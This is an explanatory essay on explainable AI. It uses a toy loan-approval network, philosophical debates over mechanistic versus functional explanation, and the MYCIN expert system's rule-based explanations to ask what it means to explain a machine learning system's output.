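# Explaining machine learning systems: looking inside them or showing the knowledge they rely on

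## What is being explained, and what an explanation could be

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Developers choose a program's general form and a procedure that uses data to set the numbers on which the program's behaviour depends. Banks use such programs to assess loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots are built on a kind called large language models. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why these systems produce certain outputs from a given input. Researchers in the field of explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, try to find out why, but they disagree about what would count as an explanation. Some want an account of the parts inside the system and what they do. Others accept an account of the rules or information the system relied on, or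 a description of how its outputs depend on its inputs.

### Three programs that make the same decisions

A hypothetical lender decides on loans using each applicant's income and number of missed payments. It multiplies income (in units of €10,000) by 2, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves the loan if the result is at least 4. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

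A programmer could write this formula directly into a program. The 2, the 3 and the 4 would appear in the code, where anyone who reads code could find them, and the lender could change its policy by editing a number.

Another program could make the same decisions by looking up one cell in a stored table, with a row for every income (say, in whole thousands of euros), a column for every number of missed payments, and "approve" or "refuse" in each cell. This program does no arithmetic, so it never computes the score of 3.

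A neural network could do the job as well. It consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Write x for income and m for missed payments, and put two units between input and output:

- Unit A computes x + m.
- Unit B computes x − 4m + 40.
- The output unit adds A and B and approves if the sum is at least 44.

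For the refused applicant, A is 4, B is 39 and the sum is 43. In general, A + B = 2x − 3m + 40, which reaches 44 exactly when the lender's score reaches 4, so the network agrees with the formula for everyone with up to ten missed payments. Beyond that, unit B can hit its floor of zero. This example uses hand-picked weights to keep the algebra short. Normally a learning procedure sets the weights, without anyone writing down the rule. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with past decisions and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors.

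### Why having the weights is not enough

Algebra is enough to understand a network with two units, but it soon fails with larger networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can see every weight and run any experiment on them, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

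Lillicrap and Kording conjectured in 2019 that such networks cannot be described briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go, and any handful of rules leaves out much that matters. A network that plays Go or recognises thousands of objects has learned many details from its data, and there may be no short description of how it uses them. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Research on the inner workings of networks has advanced since then, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says existing approaches still only partially explain fairly simple processes.

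A network's parameters are hard to interpret partly because, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) observes, no human can grasp so many parameters and calculations at once. A single weight can also mislead. In the loan network, the weight from missed payments to unit A is +1, so an inspector who looked only there would conclude that missing a payment helps an applicant. Adding the effects of both paths to the output, +1 and −4, gives the true effect, −3. The philosopher Carlos Zednik argues more generally in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that because parameters interact, often nonlinearly, someone can know their values and still be unable to predict what changing one of them will do. Networks also learn to represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and those representations may explain more than the weights would.

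Lillicrap and Kording recommended falling back on what people do understand, the code that trains the network. But people may be able to read that code without knowing why training arrives at particular weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes understanding a network's predictions from understanding how it learns, and argues that even designers with full access to the learning process may lack the second kind of understanding.

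### Opaque to whom?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give two reasons for this, which they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Either the owner keeps the system secret, or the system is too complex for any human to understand. The lender's written formula is a black box to the applicant if the lender will not show it to her, but the lender's staff understand it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity. He calls opacity "standard" when the experts do not know what the system does either, and "deep" when they could not find out even with their best efforts.

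Most of this literature starts from a definition of opacity developed for computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". If the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible, the process is essentially opaque to them. Zednik applies the definition to machine learning and stresses that it makes opacity a person's lack of knowledge, so no system is opaque in itself.

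Humphreys said little about what makes an element relevant, though he remarked that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. For Zednik, an element might be a step between input and output or a momentary state of the system, and it is relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Physical structures, mathematical states and reasons can all qualify. A list of weights would therefore leave the network as opaque to the refused applicant as before, because the weights are not relevant elements for her.

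Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person asking. This may conflict less with Humphreys's definition than it seems to, because the definition leaves open where the ignorance comes from, and a system that is opaque to every human being could still count as opaque relative to each of them. Alvarado's objection does give reason to doubt that better training or more human effort will always remove the opacity.

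### What, why, how and where

If different people need different elements, it would help to sort their questions. Zednik borrows a way to do this from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held in *Vision* (1982) that a complete understanding of any information-processing device requires explanations at three levels. Marr illustrated the levels with a supermarket cash register.

Computational theory covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers take for granted about a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order and grouping of the goods make no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals, starting from the rightmost digits and carrying. The hardware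 level covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and the register adds with transistors.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena could be explained at just one or two of them. An explanation of the afterimage from staring at a light bulb mainly involves physical mechanism. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, few people would accept an explanation that left out the two solid shapes the drawing fits.

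The lender's three programs are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Zednik, who also uses a loan system as his example, assigns the questions to people as follows.

| Question | Marr's level | Answer in the loan case | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | It turns an income and a number of missed payments into a decision | Tellers who enter the data |
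| Why does it do that? | Computational | Income and missed payments go together with repayment | Staff who decide on loans, regulators, applicants, past borrowers whose data trained the system |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | By the formula, the table or the network | Developers |
| Where does it happen? | Hardware | On a particular machine | Developers, and others when the law depends on the country |

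Here, asking why a system behaves as it does means asking which regularity in the world its behaviour tracks. Zednik retells a probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network gave correct answers by sorting the photographs by weather. Zednik concludes that, for people with why-questions, transparency is a matter of "looking out" at the environment instead of "looking inside" the machine.

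That goes too far, because looking at the environment shows only that sunshine and friendly tanks occurred together in the photographs, not which of the two the network picked up. Finding that out requires evidence about the network, and one method Zednik recommends, a heatmap of the pixels most responsible for an output, calculates responsibility from the network's activations and weights. Zednik also gives a weak reason for answering applicants' why-questions but not their how-questions, namely that an applicant's data belong to her while the processing belongs to the company. An applicant who suspects that the lender's stated factors did not determine the decision has a how-question, whoever owns the software.

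### Four answers to one refusal

Suppose the lender uses the small network and the applicant asks why it refused her. Someone could truthfully reply in any of these ways, with some doubt about the second:

- Unit A gave 4 and unit B gave 39, and the sum fell short of 44. This answer cites internal parts.
- The system takes twice the income, subtracts three points for each missed payment and requires four points, and she had three. This answer cites the rule relied on.
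- With no missed payment, or with an income of €35,000, she would have got the loan. This answer, a counterfactual explanation, cites what would have changed the result.
- The network learned from the lender's past decisions, which followed a formula that its credit committee had adopted. This answer cites the source of the rule.

The counterfactual answer holds for all three programs because it depends only on inputs and outputs. The answer about units A and B holds only for the network. The corresponding fact for the table is that the program read the cell for €30,000 and one missed payment. The answer about the source is historical, so it would stay true even if the committee dissolved. The doubt about the rule arises because 2x − 3m ≥ 4 describes all three programs' decisions perfectly, but only one of them has the formula written into it.

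### Why an output is right and why the system produced it

The lender might instead say that people with a modest income and a missed payment often fail to repay, so a loan would have been unwise. If true, that is a good reason for the refusal, and it would be just as good if the program had refused her over a typing error or her place of birth. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) writes that a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to explain the actual process of deciding.

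Some authors think that people want a justification when a computer rejects their application. According to Müller, when someone who has been refused a credit card asks why, the question calls for reasons and not merely causes. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that formulas and weights are useless to a refused borrower, who needs an argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions. Górski compares the lender to a judge. Nobody expects to see how the judge's neurons fired or to hear how the judge's mind wandered, and a written judgment is sufficient without them.

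The comparison supports Górski on what an explanation should look like, but it helps less with whether the explanation is true. Górski lists contestability among the benefits of explanations, giving the example of an applicant who learns that a model discriminates by age and uses this in court. She can learn that only from an account of what produced the decision. A lender could write an impeccable justification for a refusal that was actually based on her age. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) likewise warns that justifications can shift towards persuasion.

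### What the dispute is about

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about whether neural networks can be explained at all to people expecting different types of explanation. Some questions can be answered without looking inside the network, such as what would have got a rejected applicant her loan, or whether refusing her was wise.

People still disagree about what it takes to explain why a system produced its output. One side holds that a rule or a body of knowledge explains an output only if someone can identify the internal parts that carry it and show how they led to the output. The other side holds that the rule or knowledge can explain the output without such an account, provided the system actually relies on it. Philosophers of science debate the more general question of whether explanations must describe mechanisms.

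Both sides use the phrase "relies on", which has several meanings. Philosophers have encountered these meanings when asking what makes a person's belief rest on one reason and not another. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) reports four kinds of account. On the first, the reason must cause the belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* adds that it must do so in an appropriate way. On the second, the person must be disposed to give up or revise the belief on losing the reason. On the third, the reason must seem to the person to be a good one. On the fourth, the test is what the person would say in defence of the belief.

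These differ in the lender's case. Suppose an employee uses the formula to fill in the table and then deletes the formula. The formula is among the causes of every refusal the table produces, yet if the committee repeals it, the same people will still be refused. A chatbot at the lender might recite the formula whenever a customer asks but make its decisions another way. And the idea of a reason seeming good to someone does not obviously apply to a table.

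Requiring an explanation to identify causes inside the system does not settle which explanation is correct either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 that could compute the function on their own. On average, the units in each of these could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways. They also took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions (deliberate changes to one element) just as a step in the procedure would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

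Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, and that large networks might behave differently, although in their tests the number of rival explanations grew with network size. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to know which procedure the network relies on, because the researchers could inspect every weight and intervene on every unit, and their tests still did not pick out one answer.

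## The philosophical dispute over whether explanations must describe mechanisms

Philosophers of science argued about what counts as an explanation long before there were trained networks to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern discussion to Carl Hempel, who developed his view from the 1940s onwards.

### Deriving an event from laws

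Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") holds that people explain an event by deducing it from true statements. At least one must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. For example, an astronomer can use Newton's laws, along with the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun, to deduce where Mars will be next year. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows that, in those circumstances, the event "was to be expected".

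Some true generalisations are not laws. Hempel's example was that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, it does not explain why a particular member is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does explain why a sample of gas expanded. Hempel never found a satisfactory account of the difference.

A flagpole raises a more serious problem. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, because its length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the angle. That deduction explains the shadow. The same equation gives the height from the shadow, and this deduction also meets Hempel's conditions, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a case of irrelevance. No man who regularly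 takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite causes, so the shadow cannot explain the pole's height because it does not cause it.

Explanations that only derive an output from displayed rules have the same weakness. The lender from the earlier example can tell the refused applicant that it turns down everyone with fewer than four points and that she had three, from which her refusal follows. But the lender could also infer from her income of €30,000 and her score of 3 that she missed one payment, since 2 × 3 − 3m = 3 only when m is 1, and this does not explain why she missed it. It could also add an irrelevant condition to the displayed rule, so that the rule refuses everyone born in March who has fewer than four points.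 If she was born in March, her refusal follows from that rule too.

It also matters where the displayed rule came from. Suppose an analyst studies thousands of decisions made by the program that looks them up in a table, notices that a formula fits them, and displays it. The decisions determined the analyst's formula, much as the pole determines the length of its shadow, whereas in the program with the formula in its code, the formula determines the decisions. The applicant would read the same derivation in both cases. She can tell from it that the refusal was to be expected, but she needs other evidence that the rule produced it.

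Some philosophers keep Hempel's idea that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws, but look for a further condition the deduction must meet. Others drop the requirement of a law, pointing out that "my knee hit the desk" seems to explain why the inkwell tipped over. (Hempel replied that such explanations tacitly assume a law.) People who want to explain a system by its rules can take the first view and make the system's reliance on those rules the further condition.

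### What mechanists ask for

Mechanists hold that explaining something means showing how it comes about. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. The organisation includes where the parts are, which way they face, and the order and timing of their activities.

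One of their examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative relative to the outside. When a change in voltage spreads along the cell's membrane, it repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. Another stretch of the protein bends into the pore, and its charges let only sodium through. Sodium ions then flow in and make the inside of the cell positive. Each step shows how the next one happens, so omitting a step would leave a gap in the explanation.

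Mechanists can stop explaining before they reach the smallest particles. Machamer and colleagues observed that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in whatever a field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions without going into quantum physics. A computer scientist could likewise stop at a network's units and weights without describing transistors.

A description of a mechanism can be plausible and still be wrong. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson sketched how cells might put amino acids in the right order to make proteins. He proposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had differently shaped holes along its length. Each amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it and then bond with its neighbours. The proposal described parts and activities that could order amino acids, and it fitted the available evidence. It failed when biologists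 found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells hold most of their RNA, has very similar sequences in species whose DNA is very different. Such similar RNA could not have the variety of holes needed to make different proteins. A plausible account of what happens inside a neural network may also be wrong, and researchers can't tell until they test it.

Machamer and colleagues were careful not to claim that all explanations describe mechanisms. Kaplan and Craver (2011) made a stronger claim about neuroscience in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argued that a model in that field explains a phenomenon, instead of redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, or to their properties, activities or organisation, and the mathematical relations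 between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.

One model they examined, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, concerns people who wag both index fingers in rhythm. At low speeds people can keep up either a mirrored movement or an alternating one, but as they speed up, the alternating movement abruptly gives way to the mirrored one. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model's equation is

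dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Alternation (φ = 180°) is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. If b shrinks relative to a as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts the switch. But a and b are chosen to fit the movements and do not correspond to any identified part of the nervous system. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the equation describes the switch well but does not explain it.

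The same standard distinguishes between the lender's programs. The formula maps directly onto the program that contains it, but not onto the table, where nothing corresponds to the score. For applicants with up to ten missed payments, the sum reaching the network's output unit is always the score plus 40, so the score has a counterpart in the network, but the −3 is split between two paths. Whether this is enough of a mapping depends on how strict one is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have generally avoided stating exact conditions for being a mechanism.

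### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

Many explanations in psychology don't mention parts of the brain. A psychologist might explain how people do mental arithmetic by saying that they hold the numbers in memory, add the units, carry, and then add the tens. This is a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler ones.

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms with some of the structure left out. They took the idea of a sketch from Machamer and colleagues, who used it for descriptions with gaps that nobody can fill yet. One example is the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins, which showed the energy source and the site of production but no step that put the amino acids in order.

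Roughly, the argument is that if a person really has the capacity to carry, something in that person must do the carrying, and it must connect with whatever does the adding. A correct functional analysis is therefore a partial description of parts and their organisation, and it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in the rest. In a post called *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychological explanations describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe, so psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience.

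How much this argument establishes depends on what counts as a part. If any causal organisation is a mechanism, nearly everyone is already a mechanist. If a part has to be a structure that someone could point to, the argument also needs the premise that each capacity in the analysis belongs to one such structure. That premise is false if several capacities share the same tissue or one capacity is spread over all of it.

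### The case for functional explanation

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave functional analysis its best-known defence. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, he holds that laws are suited to explaining changes of state, such as a gas expanding, but that psychology mainly has to explain capacities, such as recognising a face. In his view, people explain a capacity by analysing it, and the analysis need not explain why the thing that has the capacity exists. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (McClamrock, 1993) disputes Cummins's view that a structure's history is irrelevant to its function, but agrees that the main goal is to explain what a system can do now.

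In the loan case, Cummins's method would break down the capacity to decide on an application into the steps of doubling one number, tripling another, subtracting and comparing. This analysis is true of both the program that contains the formula and a clerk with a pencil, and a description of transistors would miss what they have in common. It is false of the table, which does no arithmetic. Someone who knows only the overall capacity cannot tell which analysis is right, and a mechanist will say that this is why the parts matter.

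One way to resist the mechanists is to start from the task instead of the system. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* proposes that if the nature of a task does not depend on any mechanism, then functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation. For example, two applicants with the same income can deserve different decisions under the lender's policy, and so can two with the same number of missed payments. Any system that carries out the policy must therefore respond to both numbers, whatever it is made of. This is a real explanation, and it holds for the table as well, but it does not show the applicant how this particular system got from her numbers to a refusal.

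Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, went further and defended models whose functional organisation may not match that of the underlying mechanism. Weiskopf generalised Craver's standards for mechanistic explanations to other kinds of model and argued that Cummins-style analyses can meet them even though they name no components. The examples were psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects. Modellers often group activities by function instead of location. They may treat something spread out as a single thing, or add an element that the model needs to run but that they know corresponds to nothing in the system.

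Mechanists replied to both the examples and the methods:

- Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues that three of Weiskopf's example models are mechanism sketches after all. Povich relies on studies in which researchers calculate the values of a model's internal variables while people do a task, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with those values.
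- Buckner, in *Functional kinds*, went through the modelling practices that are supposed to introduce properties with no location in the mechanism. Buckner concluded that treating these properties as kinds in their own right comes at a clear cost to the explanations.

Povich's evidence identifies brain activity that may correspond to the models' variables. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses this activity as the models use those variables, because activity can track a quantity without helping to calculate it. The evidence also doesn't show that the models explained nothing before anyone ran the scans.

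Some neuroscientific models leave out detail on purpose. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) and *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) argue that such models can explain without fitting Kaplan and Craver's framework. Suppose neurons with different sets of ion channels respond to current in the same way. A complete account of one neuron's channels would not explain why, because the other neurons have different ones. An explanation has to identify what the neurons share and show why their differences do not affect the response.

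On Weiskopf's account, both camps think explanations must describe real causes. In *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, he describes cognitive models as causal models whose components the modeller identifies mainly by their function. Such a model can explain a capacity only if the systems in it could actually produce that capacity. The camps still disagree about whether each cause must belong to a part that somebody could find in the brain. In the post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf left open how far psychological and neural models can diverge.

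### What Putnam's peg shows

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a famous argument that explanations can ignore what things are made of. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses a version in which a board has a square hole one inch on each side and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches.

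Putnam granted that a physicist might deduce all this from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. But according to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), he argued that the deduction would not be an explanation, because it would bury the relevant features under irrelevant ones. Putnam also held that a more general explanation is better. The geometric explanation holds for pegs of wood or steel, and it still holds if the particles change slightly.

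Lugg and Sober both object that the long story about particles may also be an explanation, only an unhelpful one. Sober contrasts it with saying that the peg does not fit because it is green, since the colour, unlike the particles, does not affect whether the peg fits. A person who hears more than they wanted to know has still heard an explanation. Similarly, someone who asks why smoking causes cancer may want to know which substances in the smoke do the damage, even if different cigarettes contain different ones.

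Even if Putnam is right about the particles, his explanation still describes structure. It cites the size and shape of the peg and the holes, and the rigidity of the peg and the board. Rigidity matters because a rubber peg of the same size might squeeze through. These are physical properties of visible parts, and Machamer and colleagues list "fitting" among the activities found in mechanisms. An explanation without structure would have to be something like "the peg lacks the capacity to go through the round hole", which only restates the fact to be explained.

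So the example shows that people can ignore fine detail once they know the coarser structure, but not that they can do without structure. It therefore gives Weiskopf little support on models that name no components. In the loan network, it justifies ignoring the transistors once someone knows the units and weights, but not ignoring the units and weights once someone knows the formula. The formula fails for some applicants with many missed payments, because unit B stops at zero. Someone with an income of €240,000 and 20 missed payments scores 2 × 24 − 3 × 20 = −12 by the formula. In the network, unit A gives 24 + 20 = 44 and unit B gives zero, so the sum reaches 44 and she gets the loan. With 19 missed payments she would not have got it. The two units explain why the extra missed payment gets her the loan, which the formula does not predict.

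### What would change under an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward proposes a test that can be used to judge the flagpole, the pills and the peg examples without deciding in advance how much detail an explanation needs. On his account, an explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if its causes had been changed by interventions. An intervention on X with respect to Y sets the value of X, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with any other cause of Y.

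Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole. John Jones does not become pregnant even if he stops taking birth control pills. A square peg will fit through a round hole if it is shaved down enough, but painting it red makes no difference to whether it fits.

Mechanists can use this account because someone who knows the parts of a system knows what to change. Povich uses these terms to state the norms of explanation, which are being able to manipulate a phenomenon and to answer questions about what would happen to it if things were different. Defenders of functional explanation can use the account because it sets no requirement for how big or how physical X is. X can be an income typed into a form, an amount of attention or a pattern of activity spread over a million units, as long as there is a definite way to change it. The account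 also allows explanations from inputs and outputs alone. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment reports the result of an intervention, though it tells her little about other applicants.

Woodward calls lower-level detail conditionally irrelevant when, given the values of the higher-level variables, further changes to that detail make no difference to the outcome. For example, given the peg's size, shape and rigidity, it does not matter how its atoms are arranged. Woodward adds that such detail can still be relevant in another way. The generalisations of psychology would be false if the human brain had a sufficiently different structure, so neurobiology is part of why they hold, even though psychologists can leave it aside when using them.

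The account distinguishes between the lender's programs even though their ordinary decisions are the same. Suppose the committee wants to reduce the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 2. In the program that contains the formula, a programmer changes one number. The refused applicant then scores 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4 and gets her loan. In the network, a programmer can get the same effect by changing unit B's weight for missed payments from −4 to −3, or unit A's from +1 to +2. The table contains no penalty to change, so someone has to rewrite every cell that the new policy affects. "The system uses the formula" is therefore a claim about what would happen if someone altered the system, as well as about the decisions it makes now.

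That helps to settle what people should mean when they explain a system by its rules, but it does not resolve the dispute between mechanists and their opponents. A mechanist will point out that the programmer had to find a weight or a line of code before changing it. An opponent will answer that the programmer chose −3 for unit B because the formula showed what the change would do.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

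*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this literature to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the mechanisms by which a trained network works. They often contrast this with studying behaviour from the outside, with good reason, because a network's outputs alone do not show which procedure produced them.

Williams and colleagues call the contrast misleading "at best". Researchers who look inside a network already depend on behaviour, because they learn what a component does by altering it and watching how the output changes. They also use behaviour to identify what needs explaining. Behaviour can provide evidence for or against a proposed mechanism before anyone looks inside the network, especially if researchers examine unusual cases, the way performance breaks down, and patterns that only a particular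 procedure would produce. Counting correct answers on a standard test uses little of this evidence.

The applicant with 20 missed payments is an example of such evidence. An outsider who tried only ordinary applicants could not distinguish the network from the formula, but one who kept adding missed payments would eventually see a refusal turn into an approval. The outsider could then conclude that the system was not simply applying the formula, which would rule out one hypothesis about the mechanism without revealing the two units. The outsider still could not tell the network from a table filled in by copying all the network's decisions, including the odd ones. To tell those two apart, someone would have to look inside the system or intervene there.

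Williams and colleagues also think that no level of detail in a neural network is more mechanistic than another. The same is true in biology, where a neuron's firing can be one step in a large mechanism and also the product of a smaller one made of ion channels. The researchers recommend judging ways of dividing a network into parts by how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, instead of looking for a single correct division.

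This argument is based on how other sciences work, not on experiments with networks. A purpose can help researchers choose between two accurate descriptions of a network, but it cannot make up for a description that gets the effects of an intervention wrong. The formula may be all that a lender needs if its applicants never have more than ten missed payments, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know how the network treats other applicants.

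## Explanations drawn from an explicit knowledge base

One of the lender's three programs runs the same formula that staff could show an applicant. In the 1970s, computer scientists built much larger programs on this principle, called expert systems. They interviewed experts, wrote down what they learned as rules, and stored the rules in a knowledge base, which separate code read whenever it worked on a case.

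MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise physicians on treating serious infections, was one of the first systems to draw its explanations from an explicit knowledge base. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that MYCIN's designers thought users would want reasonable explanations as well as good advice.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

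MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it checked the conditions of each rule that could identify one. If it had not yet established whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal, which it pursued by trying further rules or asking the physician. As it went, it recorded each goal, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*.

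The physician could explore the chain of goals and rules with two commands. According to Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991), WHY traced the chain upwards from a question to the goals behind it, and HOW traced it downwards from a conclusion to the grounds for it.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 was whether Smith was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician typed WHY three times, and each time the explanation moved one goal higher.

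| WHY | What MYCIN was trying to find out | The rule that made the answer useful |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whether Smith was immunosuppressed | Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed (1.0) |
| Second | Whether Smith had received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune response | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them (1.0) |
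| Third | Which organisms were causing the infection | Rule 543, the "steroids rule" |

Rule 543 has four conditions. The infection must be meningitis (an infection around the brain and spinal cord), the evidence about the organism must be only circumstantial, the infection must be bacterial, and the patient must be receiving corticosteroids. In Clancey's full statement of the rule, these conditions are evidence for the bacteria *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). MYCIN had already established the first three conditions, and its answer listed them separately from the fourth, which it had not yet determined.

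The physician answered that Smith was not a compromised host. MYCIN inferred that Smith was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received steroids, so Rule 543 failed at its fourth condition. Nobody had told MYCIN that Smith was not taking steroids. After the consultation, the physician could ask how the program had ruled them out, and its answers traced the conclusion back through Rule 395 to question 23. A physician who knew that Smith was taking steroids could have used this record to find the mistaken answer or the unsound rule.

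The numbers are certainty factors, which Scott and colleagues define as the strength of belief in a rule's conclusion if its conditions definitely hold. Clancey reports that the numbers in rules of this kind mixed judgements of probability with judgements of cost and benefit. An expert might give an organism a higher number because it was important to consider when choosing a treatment. The display did not separate these judgements, so a physician could not tell how much of the 0.4 for *E. coli* reflected its probability.

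In another consultation described by Scott and colleagues, the physician used HOW to ask how MYCIN had established that an organism could grow with or without oxygen. The program cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. When the physician asked about the result of a laboratory staining test, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

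These explanations have a good claim to faithfulness because the physician read a translation of the rule that MYCIN had executed. The team built all the rules from a library of 60 standard elements, and the program used a template for each element to translate them into English. Deleting the condition about steroids from Rule 543 would have changed both the program's advice and its printed explanation.

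MYCIN's explanations were less reliable when they concerned the order in which it did things. The program could read its rules, but not the code that decided which rule to try next, so programmers wrote what they knew about that code into its question-answering routines. If someone had changed the code without updating those routines, MYCIN's explanations of its own procedure could have been wrong.

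### What the rules left out

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's knowledge base to teach medical students, through a program called GUIDON. He expected this to be straightforward, since the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain itself. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student, and in 1983 he published an analysis of what was missing.

MYCIN treated WHY as a question about how a piece of information would be useful. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in other senses. A student might want to know why a rule was correct, or why the program was pursuing one possibility before another.

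As an example of a rule without a justification, Clancey cited one that barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could display this rule and the patient's age to show how it reached its decision, but it could not show a student why the drug is harmful to children. Tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and neither fact was in the knowledge base.

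A physician who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. If an infection could kill a child, discoloured teeth may be an acceptable side effect of treating it. MYCIN had no information about this side effect, so it could not weigh it against the danger of the infection.

Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative answers. The rule may therefore have been a fair description of how the experts made the decision, and they may have had to work out the justification when he asked, rather than having had it in mind and failed to dictate it.

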